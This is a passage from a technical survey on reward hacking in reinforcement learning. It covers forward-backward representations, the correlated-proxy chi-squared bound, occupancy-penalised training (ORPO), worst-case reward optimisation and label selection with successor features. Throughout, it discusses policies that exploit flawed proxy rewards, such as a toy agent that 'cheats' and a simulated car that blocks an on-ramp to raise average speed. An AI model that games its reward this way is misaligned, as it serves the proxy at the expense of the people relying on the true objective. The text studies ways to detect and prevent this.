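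### The circular dependence between F and the policy

A long enough code makes an exact representation possible, but training may not find it. When an algorithm evaluates one fixed policy, each exact Bellman update is a contraction, which means it multiplies the greatest distance between any two candidate estimates by at most γ. Repeated updates therefore converge on one answer from any starting point. In FB, however, the next action in the update comes from the policy π_z, which depends on F, so changing F also changes the policy and therefore what F should estimate.

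The three-state example with waiting shows why the usual argument fails. In the exact representation described earlier, the trusted reward's code z is (0, 1, 0) and the policy selects working. Swapping the second and third numbers in every output of the functions F and B leaves the products of F with B unchanged, because both vectors are rearranged in the same way. But z is still (0, 1, 0), so F·z is now 0 for working and 0.9 for cheating, and the policy selects cheating.

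The next step updates both versions for a system that waits once in A. In the first version, the next action is to work, and the updated estimate is that the system will spend 0.81 of its time in B, while in the second, the next action is to cheat, and the estimate is 0.81 in C. The two estimates were identical before the update and differ afterwards, so the update is not a contraction. Zheng and colleagues prove this in general, using rotations of F and B. The standard guarantee of convergence therefore doesn't apply, but whether FB converges is still an open question.

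### Testing F by rescaling and shifting the reward

Doubling a reward everywhere, or adding 5 to it everywhere, does not change which policy is best. An exact F describes where that policy goes, so it must not change either:

F(s, a, z′) = F(s, a, z), where z′ = νz + ξz₁ and ν > 0

Here z is the code of the original reward, and z′ is the code after multiplying that reward by ν and adding ξ. The vector z₁ is the code of a reward that equals 1 everywhere, and it equals the average of B over the data. A second test also uses z₁. A policy's shares of time sum to one, so F(s, a, z)·z₁ must equal 1 for every starting state and action and every code.

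An evaluator can run both tests without trusted labels or new data. A failure proves that F is not exact. Passing is only weak evidence that F is exact, because an F that ignored z would also pass the first test. Implementations that rescale codes to a fixed length pass automatically when only ν changes, so for them shifting the reward is the more informative test.

The sign of the predictions is also worth checking, because a share of time cannot be negative. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* found many negative predictions from FB models of a simulated walker, and others that were enormous.

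Zheng and colleagues ran the rescaling test in a small world with the same structure and discount factor as the three-state example with waiting. It has nine state-action pairs, and they set d to 9, so an exact representation was possible. They also calculated the successor measures exactly instead of estimating them from samples, so neither too small a d nor a lack of data can explain the errors that remained. After 100,000 training steps, the squared error in the successor measure, relative to the data, was still about 0.04, and the squared error on the rescaling test was about 0.0001. The errors persisted when they changed the learning rate, the network or the loss, and similar errors appeared in a five-state ring. The errors were modest, and the recommended policies were close to optimal.

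### One-step FB

To remove this circular dependence, Zheng and colleagues propose one-step FB, which learns the successor measure of only the policy that collected the data. F no longer receives z as an input, and the update takes the next action from the data instead of from π_z. For a new reward, the system computes the code z as before and takes the action with the highest F(s, a)·z. This performs one step of policy improvement, choosing the best action now on the assumption that the data-collecting policy takes over afterwards.

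In the three-state world, all of one-step FB's errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps, and Zheng and colleagues report an overall reduction of about 100,000-fold. They measured each method against its own target, and one-step FB's is easier because it is a single fixed matrix. One-step FB also satisfies much of the rescaling test by construction, because its F does not depend on the code.

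The larger comparison covered ten domains of simulated locomotion, navigation and manipulation, two of them with images as input. Zheng and colleagues report that one-step FB improved zero-shot performance over FB by 24% on average. It scored higher in eight domains and lower in two, the walker (379 against 400) and a maze with teleporters (11% success against 16%). The ratio of one-step FB's score to FB's averages 1.4 across the ten domains, a larger improvement than the reported 24%, but it falls to about 1.2 without the domains that use a four-legged robot and a robot arm.

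On the four-legged robot, one-step FB scored 645 and ordinary FB scored only 246, which is unusually low for FB. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* reports 671 for ordinary FB on the same four tasks with data from the same exploration method, although it counts each run's best checkpoint, while Zheng and colleagues average the last three. Part of one-step FB's advantage may therefore come from how Zheng and colleagues implemented or tuned ordinary FB.

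The stable target has a drawback for checking a reward. F(s, a)·z is the value of taking one chosen action and then following the old policy, not the return of the policy that one-step FB recommends, so it cannot fill in the regret table from the previous section. It detects cheating in the three-state example, where a single action is enough, but like generalised policy improvement it can miss faults that take several consecutive actions to exploit.

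### Choosing a better code

The other remedies leave the rank limit in place and address different sources of error. One source is how the system computes a code from the reward. When the components of B are uncorrelated and of unit size, the FB code is the least-squares fit of the reward to B. Least squares minimises the average error over the data, so common states dominate the fit, which may be poor at the few states with the highest rewards.

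Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, keep the trained networks and adjust only the code. They start from the bound that the loss in return is at most the largest error in the reconstructed reward times the difference between the successor measures of the best policy and the chosen policy. Least squares addresses only the reward error. Computing the second factor requires knowing which states the best policy visits, so they use a substitute, reasoning that good policies spend more time in high-reward states.

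Their method, BLS, divides the sampled states into a high-reward set G and a low-reward set N, and minimises

log Σ_G exp(−B(s)·z) + log Σ_N exp(B(s)·z) + λ E[(B(s)·z − B(s)·z₀)²]

where z₀ is the least-squares code. The first term raises the lowest reconstructed rewards in G, the second lowers the highest ones in N, and the third keeps the reconstruction close to the least-squares fit. The optimisation takes about a second.

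On nine navigation and manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, BLS raised FB's average success rate from 40.8% to 44.8% and TD-JEPA's from 32.6% to 45.3%. In one large maze, however, FB's success rate fell from 51.5% to 45.7%. With dense rewards, where most states receive some reward, BLS improved performance on 18 of 20 control tasks and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks, but the gains were usually smaller. Tu and colleagues describe the ranking terms as an empirical substitute without a guarantee. The best λ depends on how sparse the reward is.

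They also tested whether longer codes help, in one maze, using features from another method, HILP, and a fixed number of reward samples.

| Numbers in the code | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with least squares | 70.9% | 74.3% | 59.2% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 22.0% |
| Success with BLS | 84.7% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.6% | 82.7% |

Least squares performed far worse here with codes of 500 numbers than with codes of 50, although the rank theorem might suggest using the longest code available. Zheng and colleagues likewise found no consistent gain from longer codes in one-step FB.

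One advantage of BLS for checking a learned reward is that it concentrates on the states that the reward scores highest, which are the most likely to be overrated. The adjusted code no longer reproduces the size of the reward, so an evaluator should use it only to choose the policy, then multiply that policy's F by the ordinary code of the trusted reward. The FB identity permits this combination, though Tu and colleagues do not test it. BLS cannot distinguish states that B maps to the same output.

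### Actions missing from the data

If F overestimates the value of an action that never appears in the data, nothing corrects the error, and the Bellman update spreads it to earlier states. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* proposes BREEZE, which takes the next state's value from recorded actions only. It fits this value with a squared error that penalises underestimates far more than overestimates, so the estimate ends up near the value of the best recorded action. The policy imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated value. BREEZE also uses more expressive networks, including a diffusion model that generates candidate actions, which makes it slower to run.

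BREEZE scored higher than FB in all twelve combinations of four data sets and three simulated robots, and in eleven of the twelve when the training data were cut to 100,000 transitions. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they overstate how well both methods perform.

With this restriction, a bad policy is less likely to result from FB's unsupported value estimates, so it is better evidence against the learned reward. But if the data contain no cheating, BREEZE's policy will not cheat, however highly the reward scores cheating. Ordinary training can try actions that are not in the data, so a good result from BREEZE is weak evidence that the reward is free of faults that depend on such actions.

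### Environments that change

FB also assumes all its data come from one environment. Suppose the two actions in A have swapped effects in half the training data, so that "work" leads to C, and nothing in the state reveals the swap. FB then learns the same shares of time for both actions: 0.1 in A, 0.45 in B and 0.45 in C. It therefore assigns working and cheating equal values under every reward, so a fault in a reward cannot be found by comparing rewards through FB.

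*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this interference with mazes whose doors move. Its remedy, Belief-FB, adds a network that takes a short trajectory without rewards as input and summarises the current dynamics in a vector. F receives this vector as an extra input. A second version, Rotation-FB, also draws the training codes from a region around that vector, so environments with different dynamics use different codes.

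In a four-room maze with unseen layouts, FB scored 0.15, Belief-FB 0.40 and Rotation-FB 0.61. For a simulated ant walking in unseen wind directions, they scored 250, 550 and 640. A version of FB that received each training environment's identity did very well in those environments but failed in new ones, so the benefit of Belief-FB and Rotation-FB comes from inferring the dynamics from behaviour. The method needs a trajectory about as long as a full episode, and Bobrin and colleagues tested only a few kinds of change. An evaluator would have to record that trajectory in the environment where the trained system will run, because whether a reward fault causes harm may depend on the dynamics.

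### Objectives that are not linear in occupancy

Ordinary FB may offer only deterministic policies, and these can exclude the best policy when the objective is not linear in occupancy. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* gives a minimal example with one state and two actions, in which the objective is to choose as randomly as possible. The best policy picks each action half the time.

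Soft FB adds a bonus for randomness during training, so its family includes random policies. The length of a code controls how random its policy is. A code of zero gives a uniformly random policy, and codes near the maximum length give almost deterministic ones. The paper proves that, for any differentiable function of the occupancy measure, some policy in an exact family comes as close to the optimum as desired. Because the theorem does not identify the code for that policy, the method samples codes at random (1,024 in the small experiments), estimates each policy's occupancy, and keeps the one with the best score. The full guarantee requires codes of infinite length, so a practical version covers a narrower set of policies.

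An evaluator could use this search to predict the result of training with a penalty for deviating from a reference policy. The paper does not test this penalty on a learned reward, but its objectives include imitating a random expert, exploring widely and obeying constraints.

In a small continuous environment with seven objectives, soft FB averaged 0.89 and ordinary FB 0.68 when both used a separate generative model to estimate occupancies. The two did equally well on ordinary rewards, and the gap was widest for constrained tasks and pure exploration. When both methods estimated occupancies from F and B alone, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.54, and soft FB's score on the constrained task dropped from 0.65 to 0. Its policy family may have contained a good policy for that task, but the occupancy estimates were too inaccurate to identify it.

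## Correlated proxies and shifts in the occupancy measure

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a lower bound on the change in a policy's trusted return, based on the reward's accuracy on familiar behaviour and how far the policy shifts from that behaviour.

### Defining reward hacking against a base policy

The definition starts from a base policy, such as current human practice or a model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is any reward, learned or written by hand, that stands in for the trusted one. It is r-correlated if its correlation with the trusted reward is r > 0 over state-action pairs drawn from the base policy's occupancy measure. Reward hacking, as before, means that a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower trusted return than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this holds for an optimal policy under the proxy.

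Requiring r to be positive rules out cases such as the negative of the trusted reward, which gives terrible behaviour when maximised but is not a plausible proxy. A policy counts as hacking only if it does worse than the base policy on the trusted reward, so merely mediocre performance does not qualify. The definition places no limit on how much the rewards differ in states that the base policy rarely visits. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. But a car trained to maximise average speed learns to stop permanently on a motorway on-ramp, which speeds up the main road and traps everyone behind the car.

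A reward model with a low error on the base policy's data always meets the definition. If its mean squared error is at most ε times the variance of the trusted reward, then r is at least 1 − ε. In the three-state example, if the base policy is the one that works 98% of the time, the error is 0.035 and the variance is 0.104, so r must be at least 0.67, and its actual value is 0.84. The learned reward is still hackable, because its optimal policy always cheats.

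### The chi-squared bound

Let J and Ĵ be the trusted and learned returns, and let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the two rewards over the base policy's occupancy measure. For any policy π that visits only state-action pairs the base policy also visits, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

[J(π) − J(base)] / σ ≥ (1/r) { [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(base)] / σ̂ − √((1 − r²) χ²) }

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures the shift between the two occupancy measures:

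χ² = Σ d_π(s, a)² / d_base(s, a) − 1

It is zero when the two measures are the same and becomes very large when π spends much of its time where the base policy rarely goes.

To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call the results Z and Ẑ. Then Ẑ − rZ has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base policy's occupancy measure to that of π changes the average of any function by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The average of Ẑ − rZ under π is therefore at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

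Both rewards in the example depend only on the state, so the theorem also holds for occupancy measures over states alone. The last four rows of the table are in standard deviations.

| | Always work | Always cheat |
|---|---|---|
| χ² from the base policy | 0.018 | 44.1 |
| Change in learned return | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| Penalty, √((1 − r²)χ²) | 0.07 | 3.58 |
| Lower bound on trusted change | −0.11 | −3.11 |
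| Actual trusted change | 0.06 | −2.73 |

For cheating, the bound is close to the real loss. But it is also negative for working, even though working raises the trusted return. A positive bound guarantees that the trusted return has risen, but the return may have risen or fallen when the bound is negative.

### Reading the bound as a check on a reward

An evaluator can apply the theorem to a policy trained on a learned reward without any trusted labels from that policy:

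1. Draw state-action pairs from the base policy's occupancy measure, label them with the trusted reward, and estimate r.
2. Compute the learned returns of both policies, in units of σ̂.
3. Estimate χ² from runs of the two policies, or from density ratios computed with a successor measure.
4. Put these numbers into the bound and see whether it is above zero.

The last step is simpler in terms of c, the correlation, over the base policy's data, between the learned reward and the density ratio d_π/d_base. The change in learned return, in standard deviations, equals c√χ², so the bound is positive exactly when c is positive and c² + r² is greater than 1. The size of the shift cancels out, so for a given r, the sign of the bound depends only on how closely the new policy adds time to states in proportion to their learned reward. The cheating policy puts nearly all its extra time into one rare state,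 so c is only 0.145, and r would have to exceed 0.989 for the bound to be positive.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation r below 1 there is an environment where some policy improves both returns while staying within the base policy's coverage, yet no policy achieves a positive bound. They also prove that for every r above 0 there is an environment where maximising the bound gives the best policy. An evaluator therefore can't judge from the correlation alone whether the check will be useful.

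Unlike a change of scale or an added constant, potential shaping affects the correlation. The trusted reward from the earlier example, shaped with a potential of 5 at B, has a correlation of −0.87 with the original on the base policy's data. By this definition it isn't a proxy, although it ranks every policy correctly. The learned reward has the opposite problem. Its correlation of 0.84 comes mainly from both rewards being low in A and high in B, but without the option of waiting, every policy spends exactly a tenth of its time in A, so this agreement doesn't help rank policies. In the canonical form based on the working policy's advantages, the two rewards are exact opposites and the correlation is −1.

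The theorem also applies to rewards in that form. Laidlaw and colleagues use raw rewards, and nobody appears to have tested the combination, which would at least catch this fault before training.

### Training with an occupancy penalty

The bound also suggests a training objective, which Laidlaw and colleagues call occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO):

maximise Ĵ(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ̂√(1 − r²)

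Because χ² depends on occupancy measures that are too large to write down, ORPO estimates χ² with a discriminator, a network trained to classify whether a state-action pair came from the current policy or the base policy. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the density ratio. In each training round, ORPO collects runs from both policies, updates the discriminator, estimates χ² from its outputs, and subtracts λ/√χ² times the density ratio from the learned reward of each pair. It then updates the policy on the adjusted rewards using proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm.

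Suppose the policy in the example always cheats. The formula gives λ = 0.148, and the density ratio in C is 50, so the adjusted reward in C falls from 1.2 to 0.08. The reward in B stays at 0.9 because the policy spends no time there, and the next update moves the policy back towards working. The optimum is the base policy, which avoids the loss from cheating but gains nothing. If λ were below 0.04, the optimum would be to cheat every time. No intermediate amount of cheating is ever best, because the learned return and √χ² both rise in proportion to the extra cheating.

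A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio. As shown earlier, an overestimate in a rare enough state can therefore outweigh the penalty while adding almost nothing to the error on the data. With the chi-squared penalty, the overestimate needed to make cheating worthwhile grows as 1/√p, where p is the base policy's probability of cheating. An overestimate of that size contributes close to λ² to the squared error on the data however small p becomes, so a reward model with a much lower error could not contain one.

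Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO in four simulated environments. In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes. In pandemic control, a policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political downsides of lockdowns. In glucose control, a policy doses insulin for a patient with diabetes, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of health. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. Without regularisation, the policy hacked the reward in all four. The table gives the median true reward for each method over five training runs, at that method's best penalty weight.

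| | Traffic (×10³) | Pandemic | Glucose (×10³) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| χ² penalty on state occupancy | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| χ² penalty on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
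| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In traffic and glucose control, the state-action penalty recovered about 85% of the difference in reward between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In pandemic control, the best chi-squared result recovered only 16%. A KL penalty on state occupancy did better there, reaching −10.24, so chi-squared was not always the better divergence.

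The results depend on the penalty weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward, and that would not be available in practice. In traffic control, half the best weight gave a median of −1.35 but a standard deviation of 30 between runs, so some runs must have hacked the reward. At a quarter of the best weight, the median was −54. All four of these proxies were also written by hand. The only learned proxy was in a fifth experiment, on a language model, where the chi-squared penalty again did slightly better than KL.

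### Similar actions, different states

In glucose control, both penalties on actions failed to improve on the base policy, while the occupancy penalties worked well. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy chooses nearly the same actions, but the reductions add up and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

The same thing happens in a variant of the three-state example. Suppose a system working in B can at any step take a shortcut that moves it permanently to C, and let γ be 0.99. A base policy that starts in B and takes the shortcut on 0.1% of steps spends 9% of its discounted time in C. A policy that takes it on 1% of steps spends 50% there. The KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions in B is only 0.014.

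Laidlaw and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. It covers any penalty that increases with the average divergence between the two policies' actions, for a broad class of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared. For any such penalty and any r between 0 and 1, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy improves the penalised objective but has a lower trusted return than the base policy. The proof uses a policy that leaves a good state for a bad one at twice the base policy's rate. As the horizon lengthens, both rates and the penalty shrink, but the extra time spent in the bad state does not.

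The environment in the proof is chosen after the penalty, so the proof does not rule out an action penalty whose strength suits one particular horizon. In traffic control, such penalties did almost as well as the best occupancy penalty. When a language model gives a single response to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are identical because the policy does not influence which prompts arrive.

### Optimising for the worst correlated reward

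Many trusted rewards are compatible with the correlation r. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) look for the policy with the highest return under the least favourable of these rewards. They fix the mean and standard deviation of the candidate rewards under the base policy, which does not affect which policy is best. The least favourable reward has a closed form, which is the learned reward lowered wherever the new policy spends more time than the base policy.

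If G is the change in learned return in standard deviations, the trusted change is at least

rG − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − G²)

again in standard deviations. For the cheating policy this gives −2.73, which is exactly the true change, while the original bound was −3.11. The match is exact because the example has only three states. Once the mean, the standard deviation and the correlation with the learned reward are fixed, only two reward functions remain. The trusted reward is one of them. Under the other, C is an excellent state, and cheating would raise the return by 4.36 standard deviations.

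A little algebra shows that this bound has the same sign as the original for every policy. It estimates the possible loss better, but it guarantees an improvement only where the original does.

Liu and colleagues also studied a linear variant, which assumes that the trusted reward is a sum of known features with non-negative weights. This assumption excludes many implausible rewards, and the least favourable weights show which features a policy is most likely to exploit. An evaluator could use this variant to check a reward by calculating the worst case for each policy in a panel. The calculation would use the policy's average successor features and the base policy's data, without density ratios, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

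The next table compares these methods with ORPO. The "true" rows give the true reward, with the base policy's score in brackets. The "worst" rows give the worst-case return in standard deviations, relative to a base policy score of 0.

| | ORPO | ORPO, discriminator trained longer | Worst-case method | Linear variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, true (−1,004) | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Traffic, worst | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
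| Pandemic, true (−12.01) | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Pandemic, worst | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 | −682,000 |
| Glucose, true ×10³ (−79.7) | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
| Glucose, worst | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | – |
| Tomatoes, true (5.96) | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| Tomatoes, worst | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | – |

The worst-case method greatly improved the worst case in traffic and pandemic control, usually with little effect on the true reward. But every worst-case figure in the table is negative, so at the correlations that Liu and colleagues assumed, the theorem does not guarantee that any of these policies improves on the base policy. In practice, all but one did. A worst-case loss of millions of standard deviations reflects a few states with enormous estimated density ratios and is not a realistic forecast.

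The negative figures also show that training did not find the optimum of its own objective, because copying the base policy would have scored 0. The choice of r also matters a lot in practice. When Liu and colleagues trained the worst-case method with nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9, the resulting policy had a lower true reward than the base policy at four values in the tomato world and seven in traffic control. They chose the r that gave the best worst-case return, which at least does not require the true reward.

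The linear variant came closer to a guarantee. With the proxy's features, its worst-case return was 0.20 in traffic control and 0.65 in pandemic control. These figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when Liu and colleagues instead used the features of the true reward, some of which were new to the method. The drop is another instance of the span error of successor features.

### When no penalty weight works

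In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether an occupancy penalty with an ideal λ could favour the right policy. In each of four grid worlds, they trained a safe policy in a version where hacking was impossible, a hacking policy on the flawed reward, and a good policy on the true reward. They then looked for any λ at which the good policy would rank above the other two.

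Let D be a policy's divergence from the safe policy, which serves as the base. The good policy beats the safe one if

λ < (Ĵ_good − Ĵ_safe) / D_good

and, when the hacking policy is further from the base than the good policy is, it beats the hacking one if

λ > (Ĵ_hack − Ĵ_good) / (D_hack − D_good)

A suitable λ exists only if some positive number meets both conditions. (The second condition appears in the paper's appendix with its inequality reversed, although the line before it is correct.)

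In the three-state example, no λ ranks always working first when the base is the 98% policy, because always working has a slightly lower learned return than the base. Suppose instead that the base policy waits in A forever half the time, works 48% of the time and cheats 2% of the time. Working is now a large improvement on the base and fairly close to it, while cheating is still far away. With √χ² as the divergence, working ranks first for any λ between about 0.05 and 0.42.

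The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable λ existed. Opryshko and colleagues derived the policies from learned Q-values, either by giving better actions higher probability (soft) or by taking the best action except for 5% of moves, which were random.

| | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, √χ² | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
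| Soft, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% random, √χ² | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 5% random, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In nine of the sixteen combinations, no run had a suitable weight. The percentages depend heavily on how the policies are derived, so they reflect these particular policies as much as the grid worlds. The test also considers only three policies at a time. Even if no λ ranks the best policy first, training with a penalty may still produce a policy that improves on the base without reaching the best.

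Different base policies can explain why these results seem to conflict with ORPO's success in watering tomatoes. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and added 10% random actions, so it was already close to the best policy. Opryshko and colleagues used a policy that had never been in an environment where hacking was possible. An occupancy penalty works best when the desired improvement is a small change from the base policy and hacking is a large one.

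For each suspicious new transition, their method simulates further training with and without that transition, scores both resulting policies with the current learned reward and Q-values, and discards the transition if including it lowers the score. It does not keep the policy close to a base policy. The method performed about as well as training on the true reward in all four grid worlds and three simulated robots. It needs initial data free of hacking, and it will accept a hack that its learned reward already scores highly.

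### States the base policy never visits

If the base policy in the example never cheated, its data would contain only A and B. The learned reward in B is 0.9 times the trusted one, and both are 0 in A, so r would be 1, but χ² for the cheating policy would be infinite. The theorem excludes this case because the base policy's data would contain no information about the trusted reward in C.

A discriminator may not detect state-action pairs that the base policy never visits. It should output an infinite ratio for such a pair, but after limited training it outputs a finite one. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO trained its discriminator too little, and that its traffic policy spent about 0.04% of its time in pairs unseen under the base policy. Training the discriminator for longer halved this share, and their own worst-case method reduced it to zero. They found no unseen pairs for any method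 in pandemic and glucose control, but suspect that the discriminator may have missed them.

Laidlaw and colleagues also stabilise training by clipping the penalty and dropping the top and bottom 1% of values when they estimate χ². This is reasonable during training, but an evaluator should not do it, because dropping the largest ratios makes the χ² estimate too small and the bound too optimistic. Liu and colleagues exclude runs that visit unseen pairs from their worst-case figures, which has a similar effect. For the tomato world, they account for unseen pairs separately by adding the share of time spent on them multiplied by the lowest possible reward. An evaluator can do the same whenever the trusted reward has a known minimum.

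Rare states are a problem even when the base policy visits them, because r must be estimated from a sample of trusted labels. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end of a confidence interval for r, computed with Fisher's transformation, a standard method for correlations. With 100 labels and a sample correlation of 0.84, the 95% interval runs from 0.77 to 0.89. But as noted earlier, 16% of 100-label samples from the 98% policy contain no visit to C. In those samples the correlation is exactly 1 and the interval has no width, so the penalty disappears and the bound becomes positive, certifying cheating as an improvement.

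If the new policy already exists, labelling states drawn from its occupancy measure is more reliable, since about 90 of 100 draws from the cheating policy would be visits to C. The bound is more useful when the labels were collected before the policy existed, or during training, when the policy changes at every update and nobody can label states from each version.

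## Choosing which rewards to check with successor features: the SURE method

An evaluator who can get only a few trusted labels has to decide which states to label. Random sampling from the 98% policy's data puts most of the labels on state B and often misses state C, where the learned reward is furthest from the truth. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) presents Successor-Guided Uncertainty Reduction (SURE), which uses successor features to choose the labels. SURE appears to be the closest existing case of directing effort to the states where a reward model's errors affect behaviour, although it is meant for training a policy rather than checking a finished reward.

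### A fixed data set and a few labels

The learner starts with a fixed set of transitions that have no rewards and can request the true reward for a small number of them. It then fits a reward model to these labels, uses the model to fill in the missing rewards, and learns a policy from the completed data without further interaction with the environment.

Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, studied an earlier version of the problem, in which the learner fits no reward model and sets every missing reward to zero or to the lowest possible value. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had found that filling in zeros works surprisingly well on many tasks. In the 2025 study, no rule for choosing which states to label was best on every task. On CliffWalk, a grid where stepping off a cliff carries a large penalty, labelling a random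 30% of the states gave an average return per episode of −1,274.6. Sampling states by how common they were in the data gave −462.5, and sampling them by how often the current policy visited them gave −93.0. A likely reason is that the learner sees no penalty for stepping off an unlabelled cliff, so the policy keeps doing it until the cliff is labelled.

SURE guards against such overestimates with a pessimistic reward model, which it takes from Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*:

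r̃(s, a) = max{φ(s, a)·ŵ − α σ(s, a), 0}

The weights ŵ come from a linear regression on the labels, with a penalty of strength λ on large weights. The uncertainty σ is given by σ² = φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, where Λ is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the labelled pairs. The uncertainty falls as the learner labels more pairs with similar features. If each state has its own feature and λ = 1, a state with n labels has σ² = 1/(n + 1). The factor α makes the margin wide enough that, with high probability, r̃ does not exceed the true reward for any pair. True rewards must be at least zero, so a task with negative rewards needs a constant added to all its rewards first.

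### Why the bound counts only the optimal policy's states

Let J̃ be the return under r̃, π* the best policy under the true reward, and π̂ the policy that the learner produces. The regret of π̂ is the sum of three differences:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J̃(π*)] + [J̃(π*) − J̃(π̂)] + [J̃(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The last bracket is the amount by which the model overvalues its own policy. It cannot be positive, because r̃ never exceeds the true reward. The middle bracket is at most G, an error that comes from learning on a fixed data set. The first bracket is the model's underestimate of the true reward, averaged over the states that the best policy visits. On the scale used here, this gives the theorem of Zhang and colleagues:

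J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ G + 2α √(Σ d*(s, a) σ(s, a)²)

where d* is the occupancy measure of π*. Hu and colleagues had already shown that extra unlabelled data can reduce only the offline error, because reward uncertainty depends on the labelled data alone. The new bound also shows which labels are useful, namely those that reduce σ where the best policy spends its time. G does not depend on the labels, although the proof relies here on an informal argument that pessimism keeps the relevant policies within the data.

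This reasoning doesn't apply to an ordinary learned reward, which may overestimate. For the learned reward in the three-state example, the brackets are 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, 0.81 − 1.08 = −0.27 and 1.08 − 0 = 1.08, which add up to the regret of 0.9. The error in the best policy's states contributes only 0.09. The error that causes the regret is in state C, which the best policy never enters, so an evaluator who labelled only that policy's states would miss it.

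### One round of selection

Nobody knows d* during selection, because finding the best policy requires the very rewards that are missing. SURE replaces it with a distribution ρ over the unlabelled transitions, which it rebuilds in each round:

1. Fit r̃ to the labels collected so far, then learn a policy and its Q-values from the completed data.
2. Take the transitions with the highest Q-values as targets. The experiments used between 5 and 64.
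3. Estimate the policy's successor features ψ by regression. Score each unlabelled pair by the average of ψ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′) over the targets (s′, a′). The score is high if the policy, starting from that pair, tends to reach states that resemble the targets.
4. Set negative scores to zero, rescale the rest to sum to one, and mix them with the data's own distribution, which gets a weight of 10%. The result is ρ.
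5. Request labels for the transitions with the highest values of ρσ²/(1 + σ²).

The last step approximates an exact formula. For any distribution μ, labelling one more pair reduces the average of σ² under μ by

gain = φᵀΛ⁻¹ Σ_μ Λ⁻¹φ / (1 + σ²)

where Σ_μ is the average of φφᵀ under μ. The formula follows from the standard rule for updating an inverse matrix after one new observation. It does not contain the value of the new label, so the learner can compute it before asking. With one feature per state, the gain is μσ⁴/(1 + σ²). SURE's score has σ² in place of σ⁴, so it favours uncertain states less strongly than the exact gain does.

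Suppose the data come from the 98% policy and the learner already has 20 labels: 2 in A, 18 in B and none in C. (A random sample of 20 misses C about 70% of the time.) The pessimistic reward for C is 0, so the targets all lie in B. After mixing, a transition in B has about 10.3 times the weight of one in C, and a transition that works in A has 9.4 times the weight. The factor σ²/(1 + σ²) is 1/4 in A, 1/20 in B and 1/2 in C. If SURE requests one label at a time, it labels A fifteen times and B once before it labels C. This delay doesn't harm the policy, because the model already gives C the correct reward of 0. But the score cannot depend on unlabelled rewards, so SURE would take just as long to label C if C had the highest reward.

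### Labels that separate two policies

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) presents IDRL, a method that chooses which labels to request by comparing policies. IDRL keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, samples several of them, and finds a good policy for each. These policies are its candidates for the optimal policy. It then picks the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain and selects the query whose answer should reveal the most about that difference.

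The difference in return between two policies is Σ [d₁(s) − d₂(s)] R(s), so states that both visit equally often do not affect it. In one example, a robot can collect four kinds of food but has time for only some of them. Both plausible routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the rewards for the apple and the corn.

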